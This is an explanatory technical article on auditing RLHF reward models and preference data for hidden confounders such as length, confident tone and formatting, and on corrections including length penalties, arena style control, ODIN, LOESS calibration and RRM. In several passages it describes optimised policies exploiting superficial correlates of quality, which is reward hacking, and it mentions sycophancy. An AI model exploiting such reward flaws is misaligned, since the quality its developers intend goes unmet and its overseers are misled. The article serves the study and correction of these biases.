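# Auditing learned preferences for hidden confounders after a known bias has been corrected

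## Preference data, reward models and hidden confounders

Developers of large language models rely on human judgement to teach qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or clarity. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The two responses and the recorded choice form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any single response a numerical score. They then train the language model itself, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. In a common variant, an AI model judges the responses instead of a person. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the reward then inherits the judging model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

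A reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality the designers want, which nobody can observe directly. Length, a confident tone and tidy formatting often accompany quality, so a reward model that learns from choices may come to favour them in their own right. Developers know about several of these biases and have corrected for some, especially length. Auditing a learned preference means working out which features the choices and scores depend on, including unmeasured features that still affect them after a known bias has been corrected.

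### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards. For a prompt x and responses y and y′:

P(y beats y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all pairs.

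The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves the fit unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another. A more serious limit for an audit is that each choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with a person who cares about the size of an object when size and colour go together in every comparison. A reward model can fit all of that person's choices using colour alone.

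### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The larger N is, the more strongly this selection favors whatever raises the score.

Training goes further and changes the policy. The standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

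In words: make the average score of the policy π as high as possible, less a penalty for straying from the reference policy π_ref, which is the policy as it stood before optimisation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the price of departing. The problem has an exact solution, on which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, build much of their analysis:

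π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. Because the growth is exponential, a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model gives half a point extra for a confident tone, and two answers are otherwise identical and equally likely under the reference policy. The optimised policy produces the confident version about 1.6 times as often as the hesitant one when β is 1, and about 150 times as often when β is 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that agree on every ranking can produce different policies.

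Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the preference pairs themselves.

### Correctness and its companions

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the judges in a preference dataset chose answers for their factual correctness. The auditor checks the answers against reference sources and finds that the correct one usually wins. But correct answers in this dataset also tend to be longer, sound more confident and have neater formatting, so the auditor can't tell from this result whether the judges chose them for their correctness or for these other features.

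The simple comparison can mislead badly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the judge is indifferent to correctness and gives one point of reward for confidence. Suppose also that, among pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer is more confident in 60 per cent, equally confident in 30 per cent and less confident in 10 per cent. The correct answer then wins 73 per cent of the pairs where it is more confident, half of those where the two are equally confident and 27 per cent of those where it is less confident, or 62 per cent overall. A Bradley-Terry model with correctness as its only feature would give correctness a weight of about 0.47, although its true weight is zero.

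Confidence acts as a confounder here. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard definition of a confounder as a variable that causally affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Confidence fits this definition a little loosely, because a confident tone does not make an answer correct. But the writer's knowledge may have produced both, and that association is enough to bias the result. If the auditor never recorded confidence, it is a hidden confounder. Using annotators' own ratings of correctness could add another problem, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that people more readily take an assertive statement as true. Confidence would then distort the measurement of correctness as well as the choice, so the auditor in the example uses reference sources instead.

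A mediator lies on the causal path from the feature under study to the choice. If a correct answer to a physics question needs a derivation, and the judge picks the answer because the derivation is convincing, then correctness affects the choice partly through the derivation. Holding the derivation fixed would remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

A spurious feature predicts the score but adds nothing to the true reward once the other features are held fixed. A confounder need not be spurious. Clear writing, for example, may correlate with correctness and sway judges, but also add to the true reward itself.

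Length can play all of these roles. It is a confounder when a stronger model writes both longer and more accurate answers and judges like long ones. It is a mediator when a correct answer takes more words to explain, and it is spurious when the extra words are padding. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard mixed case because it contributes directly, through comprehensiveness, and also works through other features such as hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Length therefore usually counts as relevant to true reward under their formal definition, and they acknowledge that this makes their method miss some exploitation of length.

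It may therefore be right or wrong to control for length. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, advise against adjusting for consequences of the feature under study. *Text-Transport* (2023) makes the choice explicit by separating an attribute's natural effect from its isolated effect. The natural effect includes the effect of whatever usually comes with the attribute, as positive emotion comes with optimism. The isolated effect is that of the attribute alone. To measure the natural effect of correctness, an auditor would compare typical correct answers with typical incorrect ones. To measure the isolated effect, the auditor would compare correct and incorrect answers that match in length, tone and layout.

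In the *JudgmentBench* dataset (2026), human annotators preferred the output designed to be of higher quality in 66.9 per cent of comparisons, and quality correlated strongly with length. By one estimate, about 66 per cent of the annotators' advantage over chance is associated with length. *JudgmentBench* warns against reading that share as bias, because better answers may be inherently longer. These figures alone cannot show whether a judge is favouring length or thoroughness.

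### Choices, scores and future behaviour

An audit of the running example could examine the judge, the reward model or the optimised policy, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

An auditor has to infer what drove the judge's choices from observational data. The dataset records which answer won, and the auditor cannot go back and show the same person the same answer with only its tone changed. New annotators, or an AI judge that is still available, can give fresh judgements, but the pairs that trained the reward model are already fixed. The recorded preferences also depend on where the labels came from. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Findeis and colleagues that a rule of favouring neutrality over information reproduces 58.0 per cent of human labels on the relevant part of the PRISM dataset, but only 40.8 per cent on the relevant part of the Chatbot Arena dataset.

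Anyone with access to a reward model can test how it responds to an attribute by rewriting an answer and scoring both versions. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the target as the average change in score when one attribute of a response changes and everything else stays the same. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute does not isolate this effect. In the paper's example, the negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos and sloppier formatting, so a reward model that is insensitive to sentiment can appear to respond strongly to it. However, the language models that do the rewriting tend to change more than they are instructed to.

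Predicting what an optimised policy will exploit is harder, because its responses do not exist yet. Auditors examine a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, the audit distribution. The trained policy produces its own responses, the policy-induced distribution. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. What the policy exploits also depends on the reference policy. By the formula for the optimal policy, a large bonus for tables has no effect if the reference policy never writes one, but a small bonus for confidence can have a large effect if the reference policy's tone varies widely. A correction that appears to work on the audit distribution may have moved the exploitation to another feature.

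### What causal conclusions require

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what it would take to draw causal conclusions from preference pairs. They borrow the potential-outcomes framework, familiar from drug trials. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the choice is the outcome. Each person has, in principle, a choice they would make for every possible prompt and pair of responses, written L(x; y, y′), and the data reveal it only for the texts that person saw. Three assumptions connect what the data reveal to the rest:

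- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the person would make on seeing that prompt and those responses: L = L(X; Y, Y′).
- **No unobserved confounding.** The choices people would make are statistically independent of which texts they happened to see.
- **Overlap.** Every combination of prompt and responses had some chance of appearing: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1.

Under these conditions, the average choice in the data for a given pair equals the average choice people would make if someone assigned them that pair.

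Overlap cannot realistically hold for raw text, since any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of what people could write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the requirement to features instead. They assume that some list of features captures everything that affects the reward, and that every combination of those features can occur. In the running example, the dataset would need correct answers that sound hesitant and wrong answers that sound confident, in long and short versions, with and without formatting. Some combinations are naturally scarce, such as their example of a response that is both complete and succinct.

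Researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, to test what happens when few pairs set the two qualities against each other. They generated choices from a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on subsets in which the two qualities correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent, but accuracy on pairs where the qualities conflicted fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. An auditor who checked only ordinary held-out accuracy would have had almost no warning of the second drop. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

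Confounding can also enter through the annotators. In many collection schemes, the people who judge the responses also wrote the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a population of medical experts and lay users. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw complex answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers. Expertise thus affects both which texts enter the data and which are preferred. A reward model trained on the pooled data may learn to favor jargon in general, even though the jargon in its training data was judged only by people who like it. Similarly, if experts ask the hard questions and are also better at spotting errors, the effect of correctness estimated from those questions is a poor guide to how lay users would choose.

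The remedy is to compare choices within each group, which requires knowing each person's group, or to assign prompts at random. Random assignment prevents differences between experts and lay users from affecting what each group sees, though the two groups may still disagree.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage from confounding in a case study of the HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged one set of pairs for helpfulness and another, with markedly different prompts, for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier added synthetic labels so that every pair carried both kinds of judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the prompt type matched the judge's objective in training, from half the time (no confounding) to always (the original dataset). They then tested the reward models on mismatched cases, such as a judge concerned with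 helpfulness reading a prompt from the harmlessness set.

| Share of matched examples in training | Plain model | Separate output for each objective | Separate outputs plus adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial training discourages the model from encoding the type of prompt in its internal representation. It helps considerably while some mismatched examples remain in the training data, but has no benefit once they are gone. As these examples were removed, the plain model's accuracy on matched cases rose from 60.9 to 64.1 per cent, so the most heavily confounded dataset gave the better result on the easy test. All the models also received the judge's objective as an input. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real datasets seldom record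 this objective, so an auditor should expect to do worse.

### Why shuffling the answers is not enough

Randomising the order of the answers when collecting preferences guards against judges who favour whichever answer they read first, but it does not randomise the answers' features. Each answer keeps its length, tone and formatting wherever it appears, so these features can still be correlated with correctness. In the invented example above, the judge who cares nothing for correctness still picks the correct answer 62 per cent of the time, even when the order is randomised.

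Even randomising which texts people read would not solve this. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomise whole texts, but want to know the effects of features inside them. Fong and Grimmer give a stylised example in which researchers assign political advertisements to voters at random to learn how negative messages affect turnout. The advertisements also differ in whether they focus on policy, which nobody has measured. Negativity lowers turnout by 5 percentage points in one half of the advertisements and by 11 points in the other, for a true average of 8. But negative messages are more common in the half where turnout is lower anyway, so the plain difference between negative and other advertisements is 10.7 points. A larger sample would not bring that estimate closer to 8.

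Fong and Grimmer show that the plain difference is right only if the unmeasured features are independent of the measured one or have no effect on the outcome. Observational researchers need much the same conditions to rule out omitted variables. Political scientists often assume these conditions without saying so. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments with text treatments, and in 66 per cent of them another feature of the text might account for the result. Generating the texts deliberately does not remove the problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer a language model to vary a chosen feature and still find significant bias in naive estimates.

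Text has an advantage over most observational data because all of its confounding features are on the page. Fong and Grimmer conclude that a researcher who can think of such a feature can measure it and adjust for it. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) explains why adjusting for everything at once, by feeding a numerical representation of the whole text into the analysis, backfires. A representation rich enough to capture every confounder will usually capture the feature under study too, leaving no comparable texts with and without the feature.

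They bound the damage by proving that, for a margin α, at most ε/α of the texts have a predicted probability of having the feature between α and 1 − α, where ε is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the feature from the representation. If a classifier can tell correct answers from incorrect ones with 2 per cent error, at most 20 per cent of the answers have a predicted probability of correctness between 10 and 90 per cent, and the comparison has to rely on those answers.

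Neubrander and colleagues' remedy is to mask the words that define the feature before building the representation. This works well for a feature like sentiment, which is defined by words such as "loved" and "hated". No similar set of words defines correctness, so an auditor of the running example can adjust only for the features someone has thought to list, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) cautions that an isolated effect is only as trustworthy as the description of the rest of the text.

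## Correcting a known bias and what the correction leaves in place

Researchers first developed most corrections to address length bias, because length is easy to measure. Some change what a reward model learns and others change only how a leaderboard ranks models, but nearly all target a feature that someone has already identified.

### Balancing the data and subtracting a penalty

A practitioner can start by counting how often the longer response won. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, did this for a mixture of about 700,000 preference pairs used to train several strong open reward models, and the longer response was chosen in around 60 per cent of them. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would therefore match about 60 per cent of the labels. The practitioner can then balance the data by dropping or reweighting pairs until longer and shorter responses win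 equally often, so that length alone no longer predicts which one was chosen.

Discarding pairs to balance length treats the whole link between length and winning as bias, and it corrects only one feature at a time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 pairs. The more confident answer wins 420 of those 600 pairs and 180 of the other 400, so confidence also predicts 60 per cent of the choices. Discarding 200 pairs at random from the first group balances length exactly but removes a fifth of the data. Confidence still predicts about 460 of the remaining 800 choices, or 57.5 per cent.

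A length penalty leaves the data and the reward model alone and adjusts the score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · |y|

Here |y| is the length of the response. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this penalty with length in characters and α = 0.001, so a thousand extra characters lower the score by one point. The formula is accurate only if every extra character inflates the score by the same amount on every prompt. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. They found that scores rose almost in a straight line for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly at the longest lengths. A per-character penalty that fits short responses therefore lowers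 the scores of long ones too much.

Shinoda and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with an agreed better answer. For a reward model called FsfairX, the penalty raised accuracy from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent where the better answer was shorter, and lowered it from 95.1 to 93.5 per cent where the better answer was longer. Accuracy also rose from 75.6 to 86.6 per cent where the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks, presumably because long answers have more of them. The penalty therefore also affects preferences for features correlated with length, but it does not correct a preference for a confident tone that adds no words.

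### Adding style to a Bradley-Terry regression

Leaderboards have the same problem, since they rank language models by how often judges prefer their answers. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version. It fits a logistic regression that includes the difference in length between the two answers, then works out the win rate the model would have if the lengths were equal. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended the idea the same year to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Their "style control" adds markdown features such as headers, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model. For a vote between an answer from model A and one from model B:

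P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + Σ_f γ_f · Δf )

Each Δf is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, measured in standard deviations, and γ_f is the change in the log-odds of winning per standard deviation of that difference. The β terms become the published ratings, usually on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

Without the style terms, β_A combines everything that leads people to choose model A. With them, it describes how model A would fare against the others if the two answers matched on every listed feature. The adjusted β_A still includes accuracy and helpfulness, but also tone, confidence and any other style feature left out of the regression, so Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) warn in *What Wins a Vote?* against reading it as pure skill.

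Because every model has its own β, the γ terms come largely from variation among answers by the same model. Roughly, the regression compares how a model does when it uses more bold than usual, relative to its opponent, with how it does when it uses less. If a model also tends to give better answers when it uses more bold, γ will include some of the effect of that quality.

Zilinskas and colleagues applied this regression to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They used 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner from the July 2026 data release, and measured each answer as it stood when the person voted. Their features cover length, formatting (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji) and language (readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety). They measured vocabulary variety mainly as the share of distinct words within a moving 50-word window, because the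 share across a whole text falls as the text gets longer. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
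| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The first two columns use 137,113 votes for 116 models. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that have every measurement. In that smaller sample, the formatting-only figure for bold was 20.4 per cent, so the change of sample does not explain the fall to 11.0 per cent.

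Most of the estimates shrink as features join the regression because the features tend to appear together, so an auditor can't read any row as the separate contribution of that feature. Vocabulary variety matters more for what a correction leaves in place, because it has almost no correlation with length in these data and a stronger association with winning than bold has. A style control limited to length and markdown would have left its effect in the β terms, where it would have looked like a preference for the model itself. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that vocabulary variety may partly reflect specialised vocabulary, so it could be a sign of substance.

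The formatting-only regression significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models. Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th place, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. In this regression, by the formula for the rating scale, bold adds about 30 points to the rating of a model that uses one standard deviation more of it than its opponent in every vote. When the regression included all the features, 36 models moved by at least ten places, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

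The regression also uses the same γ for a feature in every kind of conversation. The feature's effect varies between kinds, so a single coefficient corrects some votes too much and others too little. Bold raised the odds of winning by 15.8 per cent when people voted after one exchange but by only 3.1 per cent when they voted after several. In an exploratory split by task, code blocks were associated with 13.1 per cent higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1 per cent lower odds on writing requests.

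### Taking length out of the reward

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates length from quality within the reward model. The model has two output heads, and the sum of their scores has to fit the choices in the preference pairs. Training also pushes the length head's score to correlate with response length and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with it. Policy training then uses only the quality head.

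The penalty in ODIN uses Pearson correlation, which detects only linear relationships. A quality head that favoured medium-length answers over both short and long ones could still have zero correlation with length. The quality head can also keep a preference for confidence or flattery, except for the part that correlates with length.

Results for ODIN vary. When Liu and colleagues used it instead of an ordinary reward model to label pairs for direct preference optimisation, the average response fell from 2,416 to 1,559 characters. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5 to 48.3 per cent, but the plain win rate fell from 41.1 to 37.1 per cent. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rebuilt ODIN on a smaller language model, and the policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 17.0 per cent before reinforcement learning to 12.2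 per cent after it.

Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to correct the scores after training instead. Their method supposes that each score is the sum of an unbiased reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|)

The method estimates b, the length bias, using locally weighted regression (LOESS). At a given length, it fits a line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. Subtracting the estimate from each score flattens the trend with length, whatever its shape, and needs no retraining. The method assumes that the unbiased reward does not rise with length on average. It does not change score differences between responses of the same length, including any due to tone or layout.

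Shinoda and colleagues compared the method with others on RM-Bench, which varies the correctness and style of answers separately. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairs and the plainer style in the Hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
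| FsfairX with LOESS calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM with LOESS calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

The calibration nearly closed the gap for GRM. For FsfairX, it turned a 39-point advantage for elaborate answers into a 20-point advantage for plain ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the Hard pairs would have reported a 30-point gain.

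### Pairs that separate length from content

Kim and colleagues train the reward model on new pairs in which length and content vary separately. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write variants of the responses. Some variants keep a response's meaning but change its length, while others keep the length but change the content, for example by removing details or substituting information.

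Kim and colleagues then set the original labels aside and scored the pairs with a reference reward model. When the model scored a long answer A above a shorter answer B, they classed the pair as length-biased if that ranking reversed in more than half of the comparisons that changed only an answer's length. About 47 per cent of the pairs met this test. On these pairs, they trained a new reward model to score B above a version of A cut to B's length, and to score A above an equally long version of A with worse content.

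The method assumes that a response divides into length and content, that a rewriter can change one without changing the other, and that any preference between two responses of equal length reflects content. The last assumption treats confidence, tone and formatting as content, so the new pairs give the reward model no reason to ignore them. The labels also depend on a classifier that checks whether a shortened answer keeps its meaning. If the classifier misses a caveat that the rewriter dropped, the reward model may learn to undervalue caveats.

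Kim and colleagues tested one reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Retraining raised its accuracy from 24.9 to 49.3 per cent, which is about chance. Its accuracy in the four RewardBench categories ranged from 33 to 72 per cent before retraining and from 49 to 53 per cent afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8 to 49.1 per cent, although the average across categories rose slightly. These tests indicate that the reward model lost its preference for length, but they provide little evidence that it gained a preference for content. The policies trained against the reward models are better evidence for the method, because the one trained against the corrected model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2 per cent, compared with 19.0 for the uncorrected one, with responses a little over half as long.

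### When comparisons can separate bias from quality

All these methods divide a preference into a part that belongs to a named feature and a part that belongs to quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined whether comparisons contain the information needed to make that division. They consider an AI judge that compares a fixed set of answers, and write the chance that it prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b as

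P(a beats b) = σ( θ_a − θ_b + c · (x_a − x_b) + κ )

Here θ is the quality of an answer, x is a feature such as elaboration, c is the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. For any value of δ, adding δ · x to the quality of every answer and reducing c by δ leaves every predicted probability the same, because the two changes cancel.

Suppose a judge picks an elaborate answer over a terse one 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point. The answers may be equally good, with the judge adding a one-point bonus for elaboration, or the elaborate answer may be one point better and get no bonus. Asking the judge again cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can adding more answers, because each new answer has its own unknown quality. The comparisons determine only the apparent quality, θ + c · x, and the order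 effect, κ, which the evaluator can measure by swapping the order of the answers.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. They fixed c at different values, refitted the qualities each time and checked how well the model fit the verdicts. The fit was identical to four decimal places across the whole range of c, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

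Software nevertheless returns an estimate of c, because it adds a prior, a mild preference for values near zero. With a normal prior on each term, the estimate is

ĉ = λN · Cov(φ, x) / ( λN · Var(x) + 1/τ² )

where φ is apparent quality, N is the number of answers, λ sets how strongly the prior pulls qualities together and τ is how large a bias it allows. When N is large, this is simply the slope of apparent quality on the feature. The estimate therefore treats everything in apparent quality that rises with the feature as bias, which is the same assumption that LOESS calibration makes about length. In Xu and colleagues' tests, subtracting a length trend afterwards did exactly as well as the full statistical model, with 85 per cent recall for each.

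The same ambiguity applies to reward models. A network that reads a whole response can work out its length, so it can represent a length bonus as part of quality. The arena regression avoids the exact form of this problem because each language model has a single β but contributes many answers with different formatting. The regression therefore yields a definite value for γ, though that value may still include differences in quality among a model's answers.

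Correcting a judge that has no bias can make the resulting ranking less accurate. Xu and colleagues measured top-k recall, the share of the k best answers that a ranking places in its top k. For a simulated unbiased judge, recall was 0.86 without a bias term in the model and 0.79 with one. Among real judges, correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheaper models, did not change it for most of the stronger ones, and lowered it from 0.93 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gains were measured on answers whose elaboration the researchers had assigned independently of quality.

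The test for whether to apply the correction uses a few trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge. The evaluator fits the model with and without the bias term and keeps the term only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten labels, the test never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, which puts the true rate for a set of answers below about 6 per cent. But it switched on a useful correction only 34 per cent of the time with ten labels and 59 per cent with forty.

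The alternative is to collect comparisons in which the judge sees the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. The quality terms then cancel, and the verdict depends only on c and κ. When Xu and colleagues built sets of answers this way and gave both versions of each answer one shared quality term, the verdicts determined c. This method works for one feature at a time and requires the two versions to have the same content.

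### When the feature carries real information

In another invented example, suppose that true reward rises on average by 0.6 points for each standard deviation of length, because longer answers tend to be more complete, and that the judge adds an undeserved 0.5 points per standard deviation. Scores then rise by 1.1 points per standard deviation, and a method that removes the whole trend removes the 0.6 points of quality too. A thorough answer one standard deviation longer than average, with a true reward of 0.6, scores 1.1 before correction and 0 after it. A terse answer one standard deviation shorter than average, with a true reward of −0.1, scores −0.6 before correction and 0.5 after it, so the worse answer now scores higher.

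Xu and colleagues traced this effect in simulations by raising the correlation between quality and the feature. The benefit of correction shrank steadily, and correction became harmful at a correlation of about 0.45 in their main setting and between 0.22 and 0.60 in others. Correction helps on some real datasets and hurts on others. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tend to be better, and correcting for length lowered top-k recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, recall fell from 0.58 to 0.52. GPT-4 may favor detailed answers, as the judge does, so the drop on Nectar is weaker evidence of lost quality.

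LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look better. On one such subset, a correction for length and format raised agreement with human labels from 58 to 86 per cent, but it made almost no difference on ordinary pairs. Xu and colleagues fitted the correction to the human labels, though, so it used information that an unsupervised correction lacks.

In the Compar:IA votes, models that format heavily also have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that formatting sways voters or that better models organise their answers better, and the votes do not show which. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.70 after correction for formatting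 and 0.64 after the full correction. The formatting correction lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, though each drop was small enough to be chance. Capability is not the same as answer quality, so these results cannot prove over-adjustment, but they do not support the idea that the corrected ranking is closer to the truth. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and corrected rankings.

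### Methods that aim at unnamed features

The newest corrections handle longer lists of features. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the last layer of a reward model to weaken its response to attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and automatically chooses which edits a new dataset needs. It raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench. However, it still chooses only among attributes that the researchers defined in advance. Three other methods try to do without such a list, at least in part.

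RRM separates response features that depend on the prompt from those that don't. Its training data include responses borrowed from other prompts. If only one response in a pair belongs to the prompt, RRM labels it as preferred, and if neither does, it labels the pair a tie. A long or heavily formatted response is now preferred in some pairs and rejected in others for reasons unrelated to its style. Length, layout and stock phrases therefore lose much of their predictive value, and nobody has to identify them beforehand.

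The method assumes that an unwanted feature has the same appeal whatever the prompt. Sycophancy violates this assumption because whether an answer flatters the user depends on the opinion in the prompt. So does jargon that appeals only to experts asking expert questions. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes any causal effect of prompt-independent features on the preference. But a reward model could add a length bonus only to responses that fit the prompt. That model would match the original pairs, rank relevant responses above those borrowed from other prompts, and score two borrowed responses as a tie, so the new pairs do not rule it out.

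The researchers tested RRM on two biases, length and an artificial phrase. Policies trained with RRM wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent. To test the phrase, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. Best-of-N selection then picked responses containing the phrase less often with RRM than with an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent overall but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent on reasoning.

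**Latent-variable debiasing** comes with formal guarantees. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden variables generate each text. It aims to recover the bias-free variables and train the reward model on those alone. The first theorem requires a measured stand-in for the bias, such as length or the presence of a phrase. If every hidden variable related to the stand-in responds to it strongly enough, the method can recover all the information in the variables that are statistically independent of the stand-in. Defining "bias-free" as independent of the stand-in builds in over-adjustment. With length as the stand-in, for example, completeness would count as spurious whenever longer answers are more complete.

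Their second theorem uses several annotators instead of a stand-in, and the annotators' rewards must be linear in the hidden variables. Every annotator must respond to all the bias-free variables, and no spurious variable may influence every annotator. Under these conditions, whatever the annotators have in common must be quality. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature that sways everyone would look the same as a real one. If all the annotators in the running example trust a confident tone, the guarantee does not apply.

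The experiments cover only the case with a stand-in. In one experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in training, then varied how often it appeared with the right answer in testing. The corrected model's lowest accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary reward model. In the other, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The corrected model's lowest accuracy was 60 per cent, and the ordinary model's was 31 per cent.

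*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents **CausalRM**, which divides a reward model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. The model computes the score from the causal part alone. A second network learns to predict the choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. The training objective also includes a term that requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, and another that limits how much information the causal part can carry.

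The method does not require anyone to name a bias, but it relies on the assumption that whatever predicts the choices also caused them for good reasons. If confident answers win more often in the training data, confidence helps to predict the choices. The second network then pushes confidence out of the non-causal part, and fitting the choices pulls it into the causal part. Only the limit on information works against this, and it mainly discourages features that add little to the prediction.

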